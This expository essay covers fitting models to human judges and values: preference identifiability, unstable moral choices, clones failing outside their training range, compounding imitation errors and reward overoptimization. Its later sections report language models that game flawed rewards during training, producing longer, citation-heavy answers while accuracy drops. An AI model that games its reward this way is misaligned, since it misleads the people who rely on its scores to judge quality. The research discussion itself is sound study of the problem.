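| What the officer wants | How she turns it into scores |
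|---|---|
| Good researchers | Sensibly, with some biases |
| Bad researchers | In the same way, but as if she wanted the opposite |
| Nothing | She gives these scores whatever she wants |
| To give exactly these scores | Perfectly |

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The last two rows need little more than a description of the scores, which any explanation has to include in some form. The first row also has to specify the officer's biases in detail, so it is probably longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses what she wants and how she pursues it. Simplicity therefore can't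 distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

If an AI makes no assumptions about how a person reasons, any plan it follows could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, because its guess about the person's values could be wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the AI knows everything the person would do. In this respect the problem is worse than the flat maximum, which an analyst can overcome with enough informative cases.

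Nobody would seriously believe that the officer wants bad researchers and keeps failing to find them. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that we reject the idea because of *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people that we didn't get from her scores. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they presumably share many of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

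A common assumption is that people usually choose what they want and otherwise make random mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models, is based on this assumption. If the mistakes are systematic, however, the fitted model will represent them as preferences. Some researchers have instead assumed a particular bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimated its strength together with the person's preferences.

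For the two doctors, even a modest assumption goes a long way. Suppose they give honest forecasts and use them sensibly. The analyst can then ask them to estimate each patient's chance of survival as well as the patient's priority, and regress the priority ratings on the forecasts and age together. With the numbers above, the results would be:

first doctor: rating = 0.8 × forecast

second doctor: rating = 0.8 × forecast − 0.4 × age

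The analyst can now tell the doctors apart without waiting for the new treatment. Dhami and Mumpower note that Hammond and his colleagues used the term "hierarchical judgment models" for designs in which some of the cues are judgments from an earlier stage. The −0.4 that remains for the second doctor could still be a habit, or it could reflect an outcome the analyst forgot to ask about, such as years of life gained. His stated reasons would help the analyst choose between these explanations, even though people describe their own policies imperfectly.

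### Conduct, avowal or reflection

Sometimes a person's stated reasons contradict the fitted weights. Suppose a judge's fitted policy sets bail $2,000 higher for immigrants than for citizens with the same charges, record and ties to the area, but he says he treats the two groups equally. The analyst gives him invented files that are identical except for citizenship and finds the same gap, so a cue left out of the model can't explain it. Should a clone meant to have his values keep the penalty?

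One answer is to follow the judge's conduct and keep the penalty. Economists who infer preferences from choices, an approach called *revealed preference*, would take this view. His rulings are what affect defendants, and his statement may just be the respectable thing to say. A clone meant to help a defense lawyer predict his rulings should certainly include the penalty. But this approach assumes that he acts as he wants to, and as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. If the penalty is a lapse he would be ashamed of, the clone will repeat it in every case.

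The analyst could instead set the penalty to zero, because the judge has publicly committed himself to treating defendants equally and people can hold him to it. However, "equally" could mean the same bail for identical files or the same bail for identical risks. Suppose he adds $200 for every percentage point by which he thinks a defendant is more likely to miss court, whoever the defendant is, and he believes that immigrants are 10 points more likely to do so. The $2,000 penalty then comes entirely from that belief. If he meant the same bail for identical risks, his conduct is consistent with his statement.

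Court records can test that belief, though they cover only defendants whom judges released. His own values imply no penalty if there is no real difference. If the difference is 2 points, they imply a penalty of $400, which neither his past rulings nor a literal reading of his statement would have given.

A third approach is to follow what the judge would endorse on reflection. The analyst would show him the paired files and the court records, let him hear arguments from both sides, and ask which rule he stands by. The philosopher John Rawls described a similar process, *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments of particular cases until they fit together. The judge might withdraw the penalty or reduce it to $400. He might also decide that nobody should pay more because of a group's record, however accurate, and change how he treats other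 groups too.

Reflection seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by someone's values, because it allows that the judge may have misapplied or misdescribed his principles. Others may still object to the result. If he concludes that he does mean to favor citizens, a clone with his values will keep the penalty, and any argument against using it will have to rest on the law or on other people's values.

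It may not produce a single answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann call reflective equilibrium underdefined and disputed. They cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In another study they cite, the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. The judge's considered view could therefore depend on who leads the discussion and which arguments come first. A clone fitted only to his past rulings can't reflect a discussion he has never had, so it follows his conduct by default.

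### Do people answer the same case the same way twice?

All three approaches assume that the person has fairly stable values. Researchers have tested this assumption with decisions about kidney transplants, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that they found substantial diversity and instability in people's responses.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of elderly dependents. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in varying order.

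Participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time for the three easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Two answers differ when only one of them is unusual, so given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would differ almost 20% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

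Participants took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Close calls explain more of it. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's choices, used them to score each patient's priority, and found that answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. But analysts most need these close cases, because only hard choices show how a person trades one feature against another.

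The researchers also fitted a separate logistic regression to each session. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. This small gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise than the single-session models. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. Well over half of the apparent disagreement within a person could therefore come from fitting each model to only about 60 choices.

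A larger study with a similar design, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same instability. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The models fitted to a person's different sessions also matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart.

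Some of these changes may have been improvements. The most stable participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been getting tired, in which case the early sessions are a better guide to their values. But they may also have been working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later sessions. Another 153 participants were unstable in both their answers and their fitted weights, and personal models mispredicted their choices 16 percentage points more often than those of the most stable group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to ask people for their reasons.

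In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it, and six were unsure of their judgments. Reasoning aloud about a case can evidently change the values an analyst is trying to record. All of these studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, and the repeated sessions covered weeks at most. Transplant doctors might be more consistent, and anyone's views could change more over several years.

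Goldberg's argument for averaging out a judge's inconsistency concerns predictions, which can be checked against later outcomes. No later outcome shows which answer to a kidney decision was right, so the argument doesn't settle what to do here. Suppose a participant gives a patient's dependents a weight of 0.2 in the first week and, after thinking it over, 0.6 in the second. A model fitted to both weeks will give them about 0.4, a weight the participant never used.

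As Boerstler and colleagues point out, people may also change their answers because they are indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without any change in values. A clone that always picks the patient with the higher score would make the same choice both times, even if the difference between the scores was smaller than the error in its weights.

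## How does a clone behave outside the range of cases it was fitted on?

Researchers usually test a clone on new cases from the same source as the cases it was fitted on, as Goldberg did. Good agreement with the expert in such a test is weak evidence about how the clone behaves outside its *training range*, the cue values and combinations of values found in the fitting cases.

### Four departures from familiar cases

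The simplest departure is a cue value beyond any the expert has judged. Suppose applicants to the graduate program usually list between zero and four published papers. The admissions officer likes to see papers, but she would suspect a 22-year-old with 20 of them of having bought some. With everything else equal, her scores follow this rule:

score = 40 + 5 × papers − 0.25 × papers²

If equal numbers of past applicants had zero, one, two, three and four papers, the best linear clone is 40.5 + 4 × papers.

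| Papers | Officer | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 49 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 56 | 56.5 |
| 10 | 65 | 80.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 120.5 |

On past applicants, the clone's scores correlate with the officer's at 0.997 and never differ from hers by more than half a point. Her own inconsistency would hide errors that small, so the analyst has no reason to add a curve. But the clone gives the applicant with 20 papers more than the maximum score of 100, while the officer gives that applicant the same score as one with no papers. A neural network wouldn't necessarily do better, because many curves agree between zero and four papers and diverge beyond that, and her past scores aren't enough to determine which one matches her judgment.

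Familiar values can also appear in new combinations. Suppose a doctor's past ratings of treatment plans favor nitrates for chest pain and sildenafil for erectile dysfunction. None of her patients took both, because together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A linear clone adds the two weights and rates the combination above either drug alone. Such gaps are hard to avoid because ten cues with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, far more than an expert could judge for one study. New combinations can cause problems even without interactions. Agreement between the two officers with reversed weights fell from 0.965 to −0.18 when only the correlation between their cues changed.

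A cue can become less predictive even when the files look the same. In the lens model example, grades had a weight of 0.5 for predicting students' research. Suppose colleges start giving good grades for almost any work, and that weight falls to 0.1. If the analyst standardizes grades every year, their distribution may hardly change, but the clone's correlation with later research falls from 0.53 to 0.24. An officer who learns of the change will rely less on grades, even though her values haven't changed. Until then, she and the clone make the same mistake, so the clone still preserves her verdicts while both lose accuracy.

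Finally, people or AI systems may produce cases to get a high score. If applicants learn that the clone counts papers, some will split one study into four papers. This departure tends to cause the others too, because anyone searching for a high score will try extreme values and odd combinations, and a cue that people can fake becomes a worse sign of quality.

### Representative design

Brunswik's demand for realistic cases is part of a principle he called *representative design*. He wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, because he thought judgment develops to fit a person's environment. In a 1944 experiment, a researcher followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks, stopped her at 180 random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*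 (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes the experiment and reports that Brunswik warned against using cases that never occur or too many cases that rarely do.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of cases changes the policy an analyst finds. In 1975, Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni gave 18 San Diego judges invented bail cases that combined four cues in all possible ways. They also recorded the bail that five of these judges set in 105 real cases. Three cues had significant effects in the invented cases, but only one did in court. In a 1974 experiment by Hammond and Thomas Stewart, students learned to estimate foreign investment in imaginary countries from two cues. Five of the eight students who then judged every combination of the cues had nonlinear policies, while all the students who instead judged cases like the ones they had learned from had linear policies.

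Other comparisons found little difference. A 1992 study fitted one policy to 19 arbitrators' decisions on invented police pay disputes and another to their decisions in 208 real disputes over teachers' pay. The cues the two policies shared had the same order of importance and affected decisions in the same direction. The arbitrators' priorities seem to have carried over from invented disputes to real ones and from police to teachers, although the researchers compared the group's weights rather than each arbitrator's.

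Dhami and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also hoped to learn whether policies fitted to invented cases could predict the same people's judgments of real ones, but researchers had rarely checked. Brunswik asked researchers to use cases representative of the real environment, but even his followers seldom did. Of 74 studies in his tradition, 42 used invented cases. Of those 42, 33 combined the cues factorially, which removes the natural correlations between them, and only three built cases that reflected the real environment.

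The choice of cases can also make the same policy look good or bad. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and how confident they were in their answers. When the questions were about randomly chosen German cities, people were right 71.7% of the time and their average confidence was 70.8%. On questions that researchers had selected in other ways, people were right 52.9% of the time and their average confidence was 66.7%. A question writer who likes surprising answers may ask whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people. Baltimore does, although Atlanta has the busier airport, which is usually a sign of a larger city.

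A representative design, however, includes few unusual cases. If one applicant in 100 has some odd feature, an analyst who collects 88 representative judgments (the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's review) has a 41% chance of seeing no such applicant. With 25 judgments, the chance is 78%. To expect 20 such applicants, the analyst needs 2,000 files, which would take 27 to 50 hours of the officer's time at the rates Stewart observed.

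The analyst could deliberately include more odd files, though Brunswik warned against this. His advice makes sense if the clone will only judge ordinary files. If it will also judge odd ones, the analyst will learn little from a representative sample about how it will handle them.

### Forecasting the weather in Sydney

One recent experiment seems to show that judgmental bootstrapping works on unfamiliar cases. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 people in the United States to forecast average monthly high temperatures in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half the participants could first look at a model of the temperatures in a large US city of their choice.

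The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 forecasts for each city and replaced the forecasts with it. This reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people who had forecast without help and by 0.63 degrees for people who had seen a US model. The average errors were 16.1 and 12.7 degrees, so the gain was about 5% in both groups. The gain was largest for the southern cities, which people knew least about, and there was no clear gain for US cities.

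But none of these clones was used outside the range it was fitted on. The researchers fitted 4,320 curves, each to one person's forecasts for one city, and used each curve only for that city. A clone fitted to someone's forecasts for Denver would predict a cold January in Sydney, even if the person knows that it is summer there. The experiment therefore supports asking people for new judgments in the new domain and fitting a clone to those, but it doesn't show that an old clone would work there.

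The gain probably came from smoothing inconsistency, as in Goldberg's study. Replacing each forecast with the average of the same person's forecasts for the months before and after worked about as well as the fitted curve.

The experiment did carry over models from a familiar domain, US temperatures, and they helped less outside the US. Seeing one reduced people's average error by 4.8 degrees for US cities, 3.4 degrees for other cities in the Northern Hemisphere and 2 degrees for cities in the Southern Hemisphere. Most people's adjustments to the US figures did little to improve them for southern cities. The 10% who knew most about climate did much better, presumably because more of them knew to reverse the seasons. An old model can still help in a new domain, but someone who understands what has changed may need to adjust it.

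### When one mistake leads to another

A clone that takes actions can also leave its training range through its own mistakes. Suppose a clone of a human driver steers slightly too far left. It then sees the road from a position the human driver never got into, so it has no example of how to recover and may steer even further off course. An admissions clone that interviewed applicants would face the same problem, because each question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

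Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when it is in situations the expert would have reached, and that a task has T steps. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most:

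ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

The general bound on a clone's expected number of mistakes is T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the clone's error rate on the expert's own route. This bound also covers clones whose mistakes are concentrated in the early steps. If a clone goes wrong once in 10,000 steps on the expert's route, the bound is one mistake on average in a task of 100 steps and 100 mistakes in a task of 1,000.

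*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with T on some tasks. It also presents DAgger, a method in which the clone acts, the expert labels the situations the clone gets into, and the developer retrains the clone on those labels as well. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the clone's errors. DAgger is still a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

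Recent theory, summarized in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), improves the outlook for clones that choose from a fixed list of actions and worsens it for clones that control continuous movement. With a fixed list, as in a board game, the clone can often match the expert exactly, and Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing what the training procedure minimizes can remove the extra penalty for long tasks. A robot arm, however, will almost never repeat an expert's movement exactly, and tiny differences can grow. For such continuous movements, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth in the error.

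*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which a clone's error roughly doubles with each step. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to more than one after 20 steps. The same paper proves that a clone can reduce this growth by predicting the expert's actions from earlier states instead of the current one. This helps explain why robots often do better when they commit to several movements at a time.

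Experiments also suggest that more data of the same kind may not be enough. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of ordinary behavioral cloning grew strongly with the length of the task, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little growth when the clone's model could represent the expert's policy. The paper therefore suggests that errors may grow mainly because the model can't represent the policy, rather than because it has too few examples. If so, a linear clone of an expert who judges by combinations of cues would be especially unsuited to long tasks.

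*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined what happens after a clone controlling a robot makes an error. The error clearly died out in only a few states, and it often grew. The paper concludes that developers should train clones to recover instead of expecting them to learn this from ordinary demonstrations. This makes sense because skilled experts rarely get into trouble, so they rarely show how to get out of it.

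Imitation can still work well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that imitating human demonstrations has solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. But it also warns that a model with low error on the demonstrations can still fail in use if they don't cover the situations the machine will meet.

### Searching for a high score

A clone is less reliable when somebody optimizes against it than when it judges given cases. If it overrates some files and underrates others, the errors partly cancel in an average. But a search for the highest-scoring file favors files that the clone overrates, so the winner will usually be one of them.

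Suppose a coaching company can run the admissions clone and uses it to choose among drafts of a personal statement. The officer's scores for the drafts would have a standard deviation of 10 points. The clone's scores equal hers plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 5, so the two sets of scores correlate at 0.89. If her scores and the errors are normally distributed, the clone overrates the draft it scores highest by an average of 3.4 points when choosing from ten drafts and 7.2 points when choosing from 1,000. The search still helps, since the officer would also like the winning draft more than an average one.

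Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a boast that the officer would find ridiculous but that adds 60 points to the clone's score. This barely changes the overall correlation. The chance that at least one draft contains the boast is 1% with ten drafts and 63% with 1,000, and if one does, it will almost always get the clone's highest score.

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the ranking of the best responses with ones that reverse the ranking of the worst. Mistakes about the best responses cause most of the harm, because optimization pushes a model toward those responses. Results look acceptable under light optimization but collapse as it gets stronger.

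*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in an example with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. The flawed reward favors two bad outputs that are initially rare. As optimization continues, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Limiting the search doesn't always solve the problem. When the flawed reward instead overrates an output that is already common, even a more restricted kind of search ends with a true reward of 0.04.

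The pattern also appears at full scale in language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An inexpensive AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Like the officer's clone, this reward is a weighted sum. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

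On the medical questions, the score the stronger judge gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias wouldn't make one score fall while the other rises. When the researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them, the fall on the science questions shrank to 18.0 and 16.4 points, respectively.

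*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that took the wrong cues to extremes, as in the case of the applicant with 20 papers. After the model was trained against a flawed reward, its answers to 320 test questions were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only four.

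More judgments allow more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that the true reward first rises with the amount of optimization and then declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model. K measures how far optimization moves responses from what the language model would normally produce. Picking the best of 8,192 responses, the most the researchers tried, gives a K of about 8. Once K is well above log M, more optimization can't increase the gain and may reduce it.

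The researchers tested the part of the formula that concerns data by fitting small reward models to 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger model standing in for human judges. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99% of the variation in the highest gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The curve also fitted well after they added noise that changed a third of the comparisons.

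In its simplest form, the formula implies that squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. A company can collect that many comparisons from a crowd, but not from a single expert. The admissions officer's few hundred scores may be enough for a clone that ranks ordinary applicants well, but they allow only a small gain from searching for the application it scores highest.

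## How well do language models reproduce a person's or an institution's policy?

A few hundred scores are enough to fit the admissions officer's equation, but far too few to train a language model from scratch. A language model meant to judge as she does has to start as one that can already assess applicants and gives some weight to grades, tests and references. The question is how far her policy replaces the model's original one.

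### A court and a bank

Weller and Barkett compared the weights that language models and two institutions give to cues when making decisions. For the first institution, the European Court of Human Rights, they took 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models then decided each case from a structured profile.

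The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each set of decisions, with a ridge penalty that adds a cost for large weights so that chance patterns among 45 cues don't produce extreme ones. They then compared the weights by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ (court's weight × model's weight) / √(Σ court's weight² × Σ model's weight²)

Without guidance, similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Two other models scored above 0.8, and four of the ten were near or below zero. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would resemble the court.

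Two policies with a similarity of 0.84 can still weight a cue very differently. A clone with weights of 7, 4 and 1 for grades, test and references would be that similar to the officer's policy (6, 2 and 5) while nearly ignoring references. But the court's fitted weights are also uncertain. By a rough calculation that treats the cues as uncorrelated, even a model with exactly the court's true weights would score only about 0.9, so the best three models may already score about as high as 1,000 cases allow.

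In a second condition, the prompt described the court's fitted weights, calling the heavily weighted cues strong indicators and the others moderate or weak. Similarity rose most for the models that had started low, from −0.21 to 0.70 for GPT-5.4-nano and from −0.06 to 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a third condition, the prompt showed each model how its earlier weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved about as much as in the second condition, but Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.50.

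Across all models and conditions, similarity correlated at 0.85 with accuracy, measured as agreement with the court's rulings. We would expect this from the lens model, because two judges who consistently weight the cues alike will usually reach the same verdicts.

However, the regression fitted to the court's own rulings is only moderately accurate. Given one case with a violation and one without, it ranks them correctly 71% of the time. The judges must have responded to much that a weighted sum of the 45 cues can't capture, and a model could match the fitted weights without reproducing any of it. Many judges produced these rulings, so the weights may not describe any one judge's policy. Similar weights can also reflect different reasons, as with the two doctors who rated older patients lower. The models' training data probably included the court's published judgments, whereas an admissions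 officer's policy is rarely written down.

The second institution was a German bank. Weller and Barkett used a public file of 1,000 loans with 20 cues, such as the length of the loan and the applicant's employment, and treated its "good" and "bad" labels as the bank's decisions. They compared policies on 600 loans, half labeled good and half labeled bad. A regression on the cues predicted 71.5% of the labels, while the five language models predicted about half.

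| Model | Similarity to the court | Similarity to the bank | Similarity to the bank after a description of its weights | Accuracy on the loans, no guidance | Loans rated good, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
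| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

A regression on the cues ranked pairs of each model's own decisions correctly more than 90% of the time, so inconsistency can't explain these results. The models had stable policies, but these differed from the bank's and differed a lot from one another. DeepSeek rated almost every loan bad and GPT-5.4-mini rated two-thirds of them good, yet their accuracy differed by only four points.

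Describing the bank's weights to the models changed which cues they used. On average, the checking account's share of the total weight rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and the loan duration's share rose from 0.06 to 0.18, both closer to the bank's. Similarity to the bank's policy still stayed near zero, which suggests that the models often counted these cues in the wrong direction.

A flaw in the data may be partly to blame. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the file to its German sources and found that the standard descriptions of several cues were wrong. The standard version describes the best risks as customers with no checking account. In the corrected version, these customers had at least 200 marks in their account or a regular salary paid into it. If the prompts used the standard descriptions, a model that sensibly treated a missing account as a bad sign would have given that cue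 a weight with the opposite sign to the bank's. Grömping also reported that the labels record whether borrowers kept to their contracts. If so, the "bank's weights" describe who repaid, which is the criterion side of the lens model, and the loan officers' policy remains unknown.

### When a faithful copy isn't wanted

In the regression on the bank's data, the cue that combines marital status and sex had 0.16 of the total weight, and foreign-worker status had 0.13. These protected cues mattered about as much as ordinary financial ones such as housing (0.16) and length of employment (0.17). A clone with a similarity of 1 would apply the same weights to every new applicant. An auditor might use such a clone to find out how the bank had treated foreign workers. But a bank should not use it to decide on loans today, because anti-discrimination law may forbid the use of these cues, whether or not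 the old weights reflected anyone's values.

The language models gave two cues, foreign-worker status and marital status and sex, somewhat less weight than they had in the bank's data. After the prompt described the bank's weights, the share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth, while the share for marital status and sex hardly changed. Claude Haiku nevertheless labeled foreign-worker status highly important in 57% of cases. Weller and Barkett see signs that the models resist discriminatory weights, perhaps because of safety training, but can't rule out that the models are just bad at adopting an arbitrary policy.

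Some of the fall could also be arithmetic, because when the checking account's share of the total doubles, other shares have to shrink. A fairer test would be whether housing, which had the same weight as marital status and sex, rose when they didn't. The coding errors also matter here. Grömping found that the file reverses the codes for foreign workers, so it lists 96% of the borrowers as foreign, and that a borrower's sex can't be recovered from it.

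### Models of individual judges

An institution's weights can hide large differences between its members. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tested for such differences by fitting models to individual French appeal judges. French law lists factors that a judge may consider when deciding where a child will live after its parents separate, but doesn't rank them. The data covered 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases. A language model extracted the facts of each case, and a conventional machine learning model predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

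The best models of individual judges reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a general model fitted to 20 to 100 times as many rulings by many judges. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts an outcome with how many of the actual instances of that outcome it finds. The individual models did not work well on other judges' cases, which suggests that they learned something particular to each judge.

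The ten-point gap probably overstates how much of a judge's policy the individual models captured. It compares the best of many individual models with a single general one, and some judges may be easier to predict because they nearly always rule the same way. In the full dataset, 67% of rulings placed the child with the mother. The facts also came from the published rulings, which the judges wrote after deciding. A judge who has chosen the father may describe his home more warmly, and a model could learn to predict the ruling from that wording instead of learning the policy, just as it could from a note saying "invite for interview" on an application.

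A perfect F1 score would show only that a model reaches the same verdicts. Plunkett and colleagues provide better evidence about the weight given to each factor, because they invented their experts and so knew the true weights. Fine-tuned models reproduced those weights fairly well. However, the invented experts were perfectly consistent and judged by weighted sums, so the result may not carry over to a doctor or a judge. Few tests fine-tune a language model on one real expert and then check the model's weights or reasons.

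Developers more often describe the expert in a prompt. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) presents simulators that imitate how particular US Supreme Court justices question lawyers. One prompt names the justice, another adds a manually written profile of the justice's philosophy and political leaning, and a more elaborate version can look up past votes. Such a profile can indicate which side a justice tends to favor, but it is unlikely to convey how much weight the justice gives a precedent that conflicts with a statute's text.

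### Digital twins

Researchers have tested digital twins, which are language models prompted with a person's interview or survey answers, most thoroughly on ordinary people. These twins mostly copy opinions rather than judgments about cases, so the studies test whether a twin gives the same answers as the person but provide little evidence of whether it gives each factor the same weight.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants. The table shows how often different predictions matched participants' answers to 150 questions from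 the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics such as politics, religion and family. The last column divides each figure by how often participants gave the same answers two weeks later.

| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the participant | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.76 |
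| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The adjustment is reasonable because nobody can reliably predict answers that people give inconsistently. But it makes weak predictions look good. Predicting the same answer for everyone on each question scores 0.75, even though it uses no information about individuals.

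A score of 1 isn't perfect either. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time, two of their answers will match 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a clone that always gives the usual answer will match theirs 88% of the time. Like the officer's equation, a twin can leave out a person's random lapses, so it could in principle agree with someone more often than they agree with themselves.

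A better measure is how much a twin improves on the demographic profile. The interview and survey answers closed about 65% of the gap between how well demographic twins matched participants and how well participants matched themselves. These answers also made the twins more individual. In a check on 200 participants, twins built from demographics matched a model with no personal information 75% of the time and the person they represented 61% of the time. Twins with the interview and survey answers matched that model 64% of the time and the person 73%.

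The fine-tuned model in the table learned from other participants' interviews and answers to the same questions, so it wasn't trained on just one person. Fine-tuning with only demographic profiles gave 62.2%, which indicates that most of the gain came from the personal material.

The interview and survey answers did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants made choices such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with a demographic profile and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a clone built from an expert's account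 of her principles may not decide as she does.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favorable results. It tested digital twins built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. An early test of these twins had found 72% accuracy, or 88% after adjusting for people's inconsistency, but hadn't compared them with demographic profiles. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from political attitudes to hiring algorithms, and gave the twins the same questions.

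The accuracy score depends on the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. A separate correlation, computed for each question, measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
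| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

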